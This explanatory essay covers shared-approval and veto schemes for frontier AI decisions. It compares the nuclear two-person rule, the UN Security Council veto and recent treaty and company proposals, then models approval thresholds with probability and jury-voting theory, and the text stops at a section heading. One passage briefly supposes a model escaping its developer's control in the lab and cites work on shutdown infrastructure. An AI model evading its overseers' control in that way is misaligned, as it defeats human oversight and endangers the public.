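# Shared approval for high-stakes AI decisions, and what happens when the approvers deadlock

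## What shared approval is and how the Security Council veto works

Shared approval means that an action may go ahead only once two or more separate parties have agreed to it. Armed forces use it to guard nuclear weapons, and the United Nations Security Council uses a version of it for sanctions and war. Researchers have also proposed it for artificial intelligence, so that no single company or government could train or release the most powerful systems alone. Anyone who designs such a scheme has to decide whose consent counts, which actions require it, and what happens when the parties cannot agree, a question that is easy to leave until too late.

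The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is about the simplest working example of shared approval. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires a team of at least two authorized people wherever one person alone could tamper with a weapon or one of its critical parts. Every team member must be able to detect a wrong act promptly, since a second person who could not recognise a mistake would add little. For this reason, two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. Missile silos enforce the rule partly by placing the two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

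An approver is a party whose consent counts. In the silo, both approvers must agree, so either can block the other. One approver's power to stop what the rest support is called a veto. Larger schemes can use a looser k-of-n rule, which permits an action once k of the n approvers agree, such as three out of five.

Advice is weaker than shared approval because the decision-maker can proceed over an adviser's objection. An auditor checks and reports, often after the event, but relies on others to act on the report. A regulator that issues licences comes closer because it can refuse, but its approval alone is enough. If it is mistaken, or too friendly with the company it oversees, a dangerous action can go ahead. Shared approval removes that single point of failure but creates the risk of deadlock, in which the approvers can neither permit the action nor agree on an alternative.

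### What there is to approve in AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers produce one through a training run, a very large computation in which the model learns from vast amounts of data, typically on thousands of specialised chips. The run produces weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Deployment means putting the model to use, either within the developer's organisation or for outside users.

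Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that these ingredients differ a good deal in how well anyone can control them. Chips are physical objects from a handful of producers. Trained models are easy to share and therefore hard to control. This matters a lot for approval. If a developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests, it can cut a customer off, or all of them. If it publishes the weights, people download copies, and nobody can call those copies back. An approver who consents to hosted access can think again next week. An approver who consents to a release of weights has made the decision for good. (Theft of the weights has the same effect, with no vote at all.)

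Sastry and colleagues also describe how shared approval of a training run might work. Engineers would modify AI chips so that they begin a large job only when every approver has signed it cryptographically. The nearest existing device is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorized people act. Sastry and colleagues call the AI version speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They think it would make it harder for a lone actor to impose a large risk on everyone else, but would also give enormous power to each party that can refuse.

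### Starting, stopping and changing the rules

The term "start switch" describes joint control over starting something, but leaves open who controls the stop. If five approvers must all agree before a training run begins, a deadlock prevents it from starting. But if the same five must all agree before anyone halts a run already under way, one holdout can keep it going even when the other four want to stop it. A rule of unanimous consent can therefore be very cautious or very reckless, depending on what the consent is for.

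Nuclear practice requires two people to carry out a task on a weapon, but the US Air Force orders team members to take immediate steps against a wrong or unauthorized act without first getting a second person's approval. It also allows departures from the two-person rule when an emergency threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, provided someone reports them. Stopping is usually the obvious safe choice with a warhead, but that may be less obvious with an AI system that other people have come to depend on.

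Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires two thirds of the General Assembly, in which every member state sits, to adopt an amendment. Two thirds of the member states must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No permanent member can therefore lose its veto against its will. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, adopted in December 1963 and in force from August 1965, enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, but left the vetoes unchanged. If an AI agreement had a similar amendment clause and gave vetoes to the developers or states that were leading when it was made, they could keep those vetoes after others had overtaken them.

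### How the Council votes

The Council's founders faced a problem much like the one AI agreements face. They needed a few powerful parties to take part, nobody could compel them to, and the decisions at stake could be catastrophic. The main difference is that the Council authorizes force by states, and the governments that vote there also command the armies, while decisions about AI often begin in companies. A company may be well into a training run before any foreign government hears of it, and a vote among governments binds the company only if its own government has the law and the means to make it comply. The Council's history is therefore a better guide to how approvers bargain with one another than to how they would control a developer.

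The Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms, each with one vote. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any members. Every other decision also needs nine, but these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (Article 27(3)). That phrase gives each permanent member a veto, although *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) notes that the word "veto" appears nowhere in the Charter.

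Those votes matter because all member states have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council can find that a threat to the peace exists and have members cut trade, transport and communications with the offender. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can take military action. States may defend themselves against armed attack until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

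Read literally, Article 27(3) requires all five permanent members to vote in favour, but in practice an abstention does not block a resolution. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, trace this practice to April 1946, when the Soviet delegate said that his vote against a draft on Spain would make its adoption impossible. He then abstained, and the Council adopted the draft. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) confirmed the practice, stating that a permanent member that wants to block a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". Absence does not block a resolution either. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in the summer of 1950 when the other members passed the resolutions on the Korean War. In 1973, a resolution on a Middle East peace conference passed even though four permanent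 members abstained and the fifth, China, did not take part.

This concession is important because it lets a government allow a decision it dislikes without endorsing it. Sievers and Daws think a stricter reading would have caused innumerable blockages. An AI scheme that requires every approver to say yes, when the absence of objections would be enough, risks avoidable deadlocks.

The nine-vote minimum gives the elected members some influence. The five permanent members cannot pass anything without at least four others, and any seven members can block a proposal by withholding support. This was deliberate. The Procedure of the UN Security Council reports that when the great powers were drafting the rule for a Council of eleven, the British objected that a simple majority would require only one vote beyond the permanent five. The powers compromised on a minimum of seven votes.

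The veto does not apply to procedural decisions. These include putting an item on the agenda and adjourning a meeting, according to the United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early practice. In July 1946 the Soviet Union voted against letting Canada join a discussion of the Atomic Energy Commission's first report, but the Council's president declared the invitation adopted by nine votes to one. The powers that sponsored the Charter said in 1945 that the decision on whether a question is procedural is itself open to veto. A permanent member could therefore, in principle, use one veto to have a matter treated as substantive and a second to defeat it. The issue has turned out to be minor, and James reports no vote on it since 1959.

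### Why the great powers got a veto

The League of Nations, set up after the First World War, required the agreement of every member present for nearly all decisions, so a single member could block one. James counts as many as fifteen vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, China sought collective action, but Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and left the League. The United States never joined because its Senate would not consent to the treaty. The wartime planners of the United Nations therefore had two failures to avoid. The League had given too many states a veto, and it had lacked the economic power of the United States, which it needed. The planners addressed both by giving a veto only to the strongest states.

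James shows that the leaders of all four sponsoring powers (the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China) wanted a veto in most cases, contrary to the popular story that Stalin extracted it from reluctant allies. They argued over the narrower question of whether a state could vote on a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union insisted that it could. The other three disagreed at first, though by January 1945 Roosevelt was worried that the Council might take up a dispute between the United States and Mexico without an American vote. The compromise reached at Yalta the next month requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement but lets them vote on enforcement. A permanent member accused of aggression can therefore veto enforcement measures against itself.

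In a short research note on the UN Charter as a precedent for AI agreements, van der Merwe and Hadshar judge that the Security Council veto was close to inevitable, because the US Congress had made clear that it required one and the Soviet Union would have needed one too. They think France's seat was highly contingent. Their note rests on twenty hours of work, but James reaches a similar conclusion, even though he set out to show that the vetoes were not inevitable. He argues that their number, holders and scope might all have been different, but that the United Nations could not have existed with fewer than three. If the same is true of AI, parties that can wreck a scheme by staying out will probably get a veto or something close to it. How many other parties get one, and what the vetoes cover, is open to bargaining.

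The smaller states did bargain, mostly over the veto's scope. At the San Francisco conference in the spring of 1945, New Zealand asked the sponsors exactly which decisions the veto covered. Only the British delegate replied. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (Forde and Evatt, 1945), a cable from the Australian delegation, reported his personal opinion that a veto could not block an inquiry into a dispute. In June the sponsors took the opposite position in a joint statement. They argued that an investigation might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from the first step. The Soviet foreign minister wanted it to cover even discussion, until Stalin dropped the demand.

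Herbert Evatt, who led the resistance to the veto for Australia, accepted a veto over the use of force because the great powers would have to do the fighting. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. His amendment to exempt conciliation from the veto lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, according to *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1945). Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although all three had declared support for Australia's general position. The American senator Tom Connally had told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up a draft in front of them. The committee then approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

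The veto's defenders had a real argument as well as a threat. In their statement, the sponsors argued that states with the main responsibility for keeping the peace could not be expected to act on a decision they had not agreed to. Without vetoes, a majority could also order sanctions or force against the Soviet Union or the United States, and the Council would then have to back down or start a war between great powers. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes the veto as a safety valve, through which the permanent members restrain what they see as one another's overreach and so avoid conflict among themselves. On this view, blocking a resolution is often less harmful than passing it.

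This argument for a veto is hard to rebut when it concerns enforcement against a great power. It is much weaker for inquiry and conciliation, where Evatt's objection still stands. Almost any investigation might eventually lead to enforcement, so the "chain of events" argument would justify a veto over nearly everything. The case for the veto also does not explain vetoes that shield a friendly government when no great power is under threat. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025 and blames their cavalier use for enormous human suffering. In an AI agreement, the same reasoning would support a veto for a state that could build frontier models alone and might walk out, or worse, if outvoted on whether to shut them down. It would give little support to a veto over inspections or safety tests.

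## Which AI decisions would need shared approval, and whose

A developer could need someone else's consent to start training a frontier model, choose the values and limits to train into it, deploy it, publish its weights, or give it to an army. None of the main proposals covers all of these decisions, and they differ on whose consent should count. Some give votes to the states that could make the scheme fail by staying out, which is how the permanent members of the UN Security Council got theirs. One would give votes to the people a system might be used against. All the proposals come from researchers or company executives, and none is in force.

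### A joint project with weighted votes

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a plan, with a draft treaty, for a group of democracies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. It defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

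Each member's votes would depend on its equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members. Companies could buy some of it, but they would get profits and no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Forethought accepts this because it makes American participation more likely and decisions quicker. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting its alignment targets (the fundamental rules for how it should behave).

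No major decision can pass without the United States, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. No other state has a veto of its own, but any four founders can block a decision, because the remaining five are too few to pass it. The four chip states could do this together, and so could the four English-speaking allies. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, four of them could stop a release with 7.5% of the equity. Forethought hopes China will join later, but China could not block a decision on its own. Even if it bought all 23 points on sale, it would have at most about a quarter of the votes, and blocking takes more than a third.

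How much the two-thirds vote adds to the founders' count depends on which equity carries votes. The draft treaty allots votes in proportion to equity but gives none to companies. It also lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members get and non-members in good standing don't. This suggests that the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes, but no clause confirms this.

| Who votes | Points of equity that vote | US share of the vote | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
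|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and countries that have bought all 23 points on sale | 90 | 57.8% | No, it is 8 points short |
| All of these | 100 | 52.0% | No, it is 14.7 points short |

The United States can reach two thirds alone as long as no more than 78 points carry votes. If the 10 reserved points carry no votes, the United States would need a partner only if other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. Points that companies buy never carry votes, so if companies bought 12, the United States would never need a partner. Its control is greatest at the start, when the project would choose a lab to do the work and write the first alignment targets.

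At that stage the founders' count is the only thing that stops the United States from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty leaves it out. The treaty requires two thirds of the vote share and nothing more. Under that wording the United States could choose the developer, deploy models, publish weights and amend the treaty without a single ally. It could also keep this position, because excluding a would-be member is itself a major decision, and it could turn away the buyers whose votes would dilute its own. The omission looks more like a slip than a design. Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress and expects its specifics to be wrong, and its stated aim is to put meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. Anyone who borrows the plan should borrow the voting rule from the proposal and not from the treaty. (The smaller founders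 would have physical checks too, including off switches for the data centres and parts of the encrypted weights.)

The list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run, although Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The treaty requires members to get the project's approval for any outside run above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic in a computation, but that approval is not on the list either. A simple majority would therefore make all these decisions, which means the United States would. A two-thirds vote would set the project's policy on when scaling up is safe, so the members could write conditions on training into that policy.

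Forethought does not say what happens if a vote deadlocks. If a vote on deployment fails, the model goes unused, which is the cautious outcome. A failed vote on alignment targets could be worse, because the United States might keep training the model while the founders still disagree about what to train it to do.

Forethought counts it as an advantage that the plan is less exposed to Security Council stalemate than a project led by the United Nations would be. That is fair, since the plan has one veto instead of five. But it achieves this by giving China and Russia no veto, and either could respond by building AGI itself. The project would offer cheap access and a share of the equity to countries that agree not to build AGI, and would exclude the rest from trade in AI. The plan's largest uncertainty, which no voting rule can resolve, is whether these terms would be enough for a state that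 expects to fall permanently behind.

### A ban with two vetoes

If the aim is to stop everyone from building the most powerful systems, China has to be among the approvers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute start from this premise in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so their draft agreement gives the two countries equal control.

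The articles sort training runs by the amount of computation. States would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The ban would restrict developers immediately, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. Forethought's treaty, by comparison, would first require permission at 10²⁷ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the 10²² threshold for approval in roughly a week.

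For a run in the middle band, a government first reports the plan to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. The report includes all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it begins. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either may refuse the run or demand changes. The rule applies in every member country, so a laboratory in France would need signatures from both the American and the Chinese inspector.

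This is a k-of-n rule with both numbers set at two, and it would apply to a great many runs. Either power could use its signature to hold up a competitor or to trade consent for something unrelated, since the article on training does not limit the grounds for refusal. The technical body can ease the load by granting carve-outs, with a presumption of approval, for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe, but either power can veto those too.

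An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sits above the inspectors. It appoints the head of the technical body, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspect sites and amends the agreement. All of its own initiatives need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other states may suggest amendments, and the council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote.

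Scher and colleagues keep the council small because more members would make the agreement harder to change. They leave its later membership open, but they name the Security Council's permanent members among the states that will join the agreement only if it suits their interests. If France, Russia and the United Kingdom all won seats as a condition of joining, the council would have the same five veto holders as the Security Council, but no elected members to bargain with them.

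Under the draft, if the council cannot reach consensus on a change to the limits, the change is not adopted. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits, but it makes tightening them equally hard. By an estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The agreement also bans research into better training methods, which should slow this trend, but if some of that research continued anyway, a limit that the council could not agree to lower would still allow more capable models over time. The head of the technical body can change the limits immediately when waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty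 days unless both powers approve it.

The vetoes cause more trouble when the decision is whether to stop a run. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause, but the article on the council lets each member veto that body's decisions. As the text stands, China could lift a pause on a Chinese run, and the United States could do the same for an American one. A drafter should exempt pause orders from the veto, which would be easy to do.

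Inspections have a similar flaw. Any member state can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where it suspects forbidden work, but the council must approve it by consensus. Either of the council's two members, the countries most able to cheat, can therefore block an inspection of itself. This is close to the veto over inquiries that Evatt resisted in 1945. One possible remedy is to adapt the Yalta rule, under which parties to some disputes must abstain. If one member abstained, though, the other could order inspections alone. That may be tolerable, because the draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

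Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run their own intelligence effort to catch violations rather than rely on the council, and the technical body would give both everything it learned. A country with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could ultimately act alone, even by force, and the council would review the action afterwards. This exception has some logic, since an emergency may leave no time for a vote. But it leaves the hardest decision in the scheme, whether to launch something like an air strike, outside shared approval, even though a modest training run requires two signatures.

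The agreement would place few limits on deployment. People could go on using existing models, and the draft concentrates on training because controls on use would have to be more invasive. This approach works only if training stops before a developer has produced a dangerous model.

### Signatures on chips and vetoes in universities

Both treaties rely on governments to make their companies obey. The shared "start switch" that Sastry and colleagues described would build the rule into the chips themselves. The approvers need not be states. They might be regulators and independent auditors within one country, perhaps joined by an international body. The switch could also cover the riskiest uses of a trained model, which neither treaty covers in this way.

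Here a disagreement stops the job automatically, because an unsigned job does not run. The approvers don't have to enforce their decision, but every refusal takes effect, even a mistaken or self-serving one. Besides warning about the power of each veto-holder, Sastry and colleagues point out that well-meant efforts to let many affected parties refuse have blocked desirable projects, including some that would have advanced the goals the vetoes were intended to serve. For example, an auditor might refuse a run that would have produced a better safety tool, and nobody would ever see what the refusal had prevented.

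Approvers also need the details of a run to judge its risk, but a developer will not want to share those details with outsiders who might leak them. Sastry and colleagues suggest carefully limiting what the approvers see. They also raise the possibility of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. The draft agreement on superintelligence would instead let its technical staff see all the code and data under supervision, and have them share information about declared runs with both Washington and Beijing. This would give the approvers much better grounds for a decision, but companies would have to accept that a rival power will learn a good deal about their work. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that need continuing approval from several countries, as a way to deter a member from leaving, but they leave these chips out of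 their draft.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) would give the power to approve decisions to people who might be harmed by AI's use, whereas the schemes so far give it to those who have power over AI or legal authority to supervise it. The paper deals with military AI and proposes that researchers' institutions have a protected right to refuse the transfer or deployment of a system. The grounds for refusal would be narrow and set in advance, such as a credible prospect of military use, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, or a breach of international law. No new treaty would be necessary, because universities could set up veto committees and change their contracts, and funders could attach conditions to grants. On a committee that deals with surveillance, representatives of the communities being watched would have the same decision-making power as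 technical experts.

Sahoo and colleagues call for collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation, but the main text sets no voting threshold. Giving every member a veto would let a single representative stop a project, while a simple majority rule might let the technical experts outvote the people the committee exists to protect.

They support the idea with a small mathematical model of why voluntary restraint fails. An institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average restraint is *m*. Its payoff is

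β(1 − *r*)*m* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

The first term is the advantage an institution gets from being less restrained than others, the second is the reputation it gains from restraint, and the third is what it loses through restraint. If all institutions behave alike, setting the derivative to zero gives *r* = γ/(2κ + β). With the default values of β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6, restraint is 0.15, so nearly all institutions take the military money.

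When the model includes a veto, restraint equals whatever level the veto enforces. The model is a reasonable sketch of the problem, but it assumes that the veto works. In practice, an army that one university turns away can go to another, so the competition in the model would reappear between institutions with veto committees and those without. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the danger that hostile actors will capture a committee. They also say that the veto should not extend to publication, so if a laboratory publishes its weights, the committee can no longer block anyone from using them.

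### One government, or an agreement among companies

Executives of two leading AI companies have proposed limits that don't require several independent approvers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that government should be able to block or reverse the deployment of a dangerous model. He compared this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical tests before it can carry passengers. Models above some threshold of computation would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

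The testers could belong to a government agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would assess the risk and advise the government, which would be the single approver deciding whether that risk is acceptable. Amodei would restrict the power to the four risks and wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These safeguards would have to check the government's decisions in place of a second approver. Courts could enforce them after a decision, which would help a company whose model the government had wrongly blocked but would do much less to protect the public from a model it had wrongly allowed.

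A single approver cannot deadlock, and the scheme fits into ordinary national law, but it was still a large step when he proposed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The accusation deserves some weight, since tests cost a large company proportionately less than a small one, but the same is true of aircraft certification, which few people would give up.

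The proposal covers deployment but leaves the decision to start training to the developer, so its usefulness depends on how much harm a model could do before release if it escaped control in the lab or was stolen. Amodei partly addresses this with security standards for model weights, and he says stricter measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Reversing a deployment also requires a way to turn the system off. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion page to the essay, lists infrastructure for containing or shutting down systems outside their developers' control as an area that needs much more work.

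OpenAI's leaders have put more emphasis on what developers could agree among themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. The decision covered is thus whether to pass a given level of capability, rather than whether to start a training run or release a model.

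A limit of that kind needs a measure that all the labs accept. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of ten means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. A lab could report this single number without revealing how it built the model. But two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do after further training or with tools. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they settle for limiting computation, counted in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

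The more basic difficulty is choosing who judges the safeguards, because the judge would hold the real power of approval. If the labs judged one another, each would have a commercial reason to hold back its rivals and a reason to be lenient about any step it was about to take itself. A pact also binds only the companies that accept it. OpenAI has said it will pursue voluntary industry standards with or without government support, and will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Limits that start as a pact could later become law this way, but until then a lab can refuse a new limit it dislikes.

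### The schemes side by side

Of the two treaty drafts, only the one by Scher and colleagues has an explicit rule for when the approvers disagree. For most of the other schemes, the last column gives the result implied by how the scheme works.

| Scheme | Decision covered | Whose consent counts | Rule | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, proposal | Alignment targets, deployment, release of weights | Member countries by equity, and the nine founders | Two thirds of votes, plus six founders | No provision; the motion fails |
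| Forethought, draft treaty | The same, plus choice of developer, exclusion of members, enforcement and amendments | Member countries by equity | Two thirds of votes | No provision; the US may be able to decide alone at first |
| Scher and colleagues, monitored runs | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors | Both, in writing | The run does not start |
| Scher and colleagues, Executive Council | Inspections, overall policy, amendments | The US and China at first | Consensus | The change is not adopted |
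| Sastry and colleagues | Large training runs and risky uses of trained models | Open: regulators, auditors or an international body | Every approver signs | The chips do not start the job |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Transfer and deployment for military or abusive uses | Institutional committees that include affected communities | Collective decision, with no threshold in the main text | Appeal |
| Amodei | Deployment of models above a computation threshold | One government, after third-party tests | The government decides, within four areas of risk | There is no second approver |
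| OpenAI (Altman and Brockman) | Passing an agreed limit on capability | The labs | Agreed limits, with safeguards before each step | A lab that rejects the limit is not bound by it |

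## Choosing how many approvals to require

These schemes set different thresholds, but any threshold high enough to stop dangerous releases will also stop some harmless ones, and lowering it to let those through risks approving dangerous ones too.

Suppose five approvers judge a release independently. Each approves a safe release with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If a rule requires at least *k* approvals out of *n*, and each approver says yes with probability *p*, the chance that the release goes ahead is

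Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* approvers out of *n*. For four approvals out of five and a safe release, this comes to 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or about 0.92.

| Approvals required out of five | Safe release goes ahead | Unsafe release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99% | 5.8% |
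| 2 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 67% |

A single licensing authority with the same judgement as each approver would approve 90% of safe releases and 20% of unsafe ones. Requiring four out of five approvals does better on both counts, so shared approval doesn't have to be unanimous to improve on a single authority.

Requiring a fifth approval stops another 0.64% of unsafe releases, but also another 33% of safe ones. If half of all proposals are unsafe, the fifth approval is worthwhile only if a wrongful permission is more than 51 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, compared with 1.4 times for the fourth. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, the ratio for the fifth rises to about 460. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic might well meet that threshold, but offering hosted access that the developer can withdraw next week probably doesn't.

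### Shared evidence and private interests

The 0.03% comes from raising 0.2 to the fifth power, which is valid only if the approvers err independently. Most of them will read the same safety report, based on the same tests. Suppose that in one case in ten all five follow the report, and otherwise they judge for themselves. Unanimity then passes an unsafe release 2% of the time, more than 60 times as often as before. No threshold can bring the rate below 2%, because a flaw in the report misleads all the approvers at once. A second set of tests by a separate team would help more than a fifth approver.

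Approvers may also vote according to their own interests, regardless of the test results. If one of the five is a rival that refuses everything, a unanimity rule blocks every release. A four-out-of-five rule effectively becomes four out of four and passes 66% of safe releases. Tsebelis (2000) makes the same point about parliaments in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. A party that always votes no turns a requirement of four votes out of six into four out of five. Abstentions have the same effect when a rule requires a fixed number of yes votes. The Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, or 60%, but if three members abstain, it needs nine of the other twelve, or 75%.

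A lenient approver causes the opposite problem. If one of the five is the developer's own government and approves everything, a rule of three out of five lets through 18% of unsafe releases. Four out of five works tolerably well with one biased member of either kind, since here it would let through only 3%.

Bribery or pressure could bias the whole panel. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that a unanimous verdict deserves suspicion when someone may have bribed or pressured the judges, because an honest panel and a corrupted one look most alike when everyone agrees. It defends a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. Unanimous approval of an AI release is a reason to check where the approvers got their evidence, though not a reason to block the release.

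### When approvers vote against their own evidence

In a 1998 article on juries, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that requiring unanimity to convict can lead to more wrongful convictions, even when every juror wants the right verdict.

The same logic applies when five people must all approve an AI release and one of them has seen a worrying test result. Her refusal changes the outcome only if the other four approve. But if four people who judged separately all approved, the release is probably safe. With the probabilities above and even odds at the start, their approvals multiply the odds of safety by (0.9/0.2)⁴, or about 410, and her own bad result divides them by 8, leaving odds of about 51 to 1 in favour of safety. She should therefore approve despite her own evidence, unless she thinks a wrongful permission is more than 51 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

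If every approver reasons this way, the other four approvals become weak evidence that a release is safe. Suppose passing an unsafe release is as bad as blocking a safe one. In equilibrium, where no approver can do better by voting differently, an approver with a bad result votes yes 45% of the time. Requiring all five approvals then passes 5.6% of unsafe releases, about the same as requiring three, and blocks a quarter of safe ones. With twelve approvers, unanimity passes 7.7% of unsafe releases, while requiring a majority of seven passes 0.4%.

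The effect disappears when the approvers consider a disaster bad enough. Once the ratio exceeds 51, each of the five approvers votes on her own evidence, and requiring five approvals also becomes better than requiring four. Strategic voting is therefore a weak objection to requiring unanimity for the most serious decisions.

Experiments support only part of the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) compared majority and unanimity rules in groups of three or six, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many people did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. Yet the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) changed the model to allow either discussion among jurors or a mistrial when they disagree. In both versions, under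 fairly general conditions, jurors can do no better than vote honestly, and unanimity produces the fewest errors. Approvers of AI systems will talk to each other, and a developer can usually resubmit a release that fails. A member that blocks releases for its own advantage seems a more serious worry than one that votes strategically against its own information.

### Whose judgement decides

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes perhaps the best-known argument for requiring agreement at all. It considers several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, the harm can happen because just one person overestimates its value, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows. Several laboratories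 that could each publish the same dangerous model would be in this position.

In their model, each person's error in estimating an action's value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the action's true value is −1, one person deciding alone will wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about half with four people and 58% with five. A majority vote among the five would reduce the chance of acting to 3%.

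Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes, such as those in the UN Security Council, create the same problem in reverse. If an action has a true value of +1 and any of five people can block it, the chance that at least one of them wrongly does so is also 58%. The argument therefore supports collective decisions, but not a requirement for unanimity. In their five-person model, a majority vote does almost as well as people who knew the true value would.

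They also take seriously the objection that mavericks have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, and most people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply partly that such successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also note that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action, as with publishing a model's weights.

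Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a proposal passes exactly when the *k*th most favourable approver supports it. If one approval is enough, the most favourable approver decides. If all must agree, the least favourable decides, and if three of five must agree, the middle one decides.

If approval must be unanimous, permitting an AI system depends on the most cautious approver, who will be the last to agree, while restricting one depends on the most risk-tolerant. A designer who wants caution in both cases should require many approvals to permit a system and few to restrict it.

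### What another member adds

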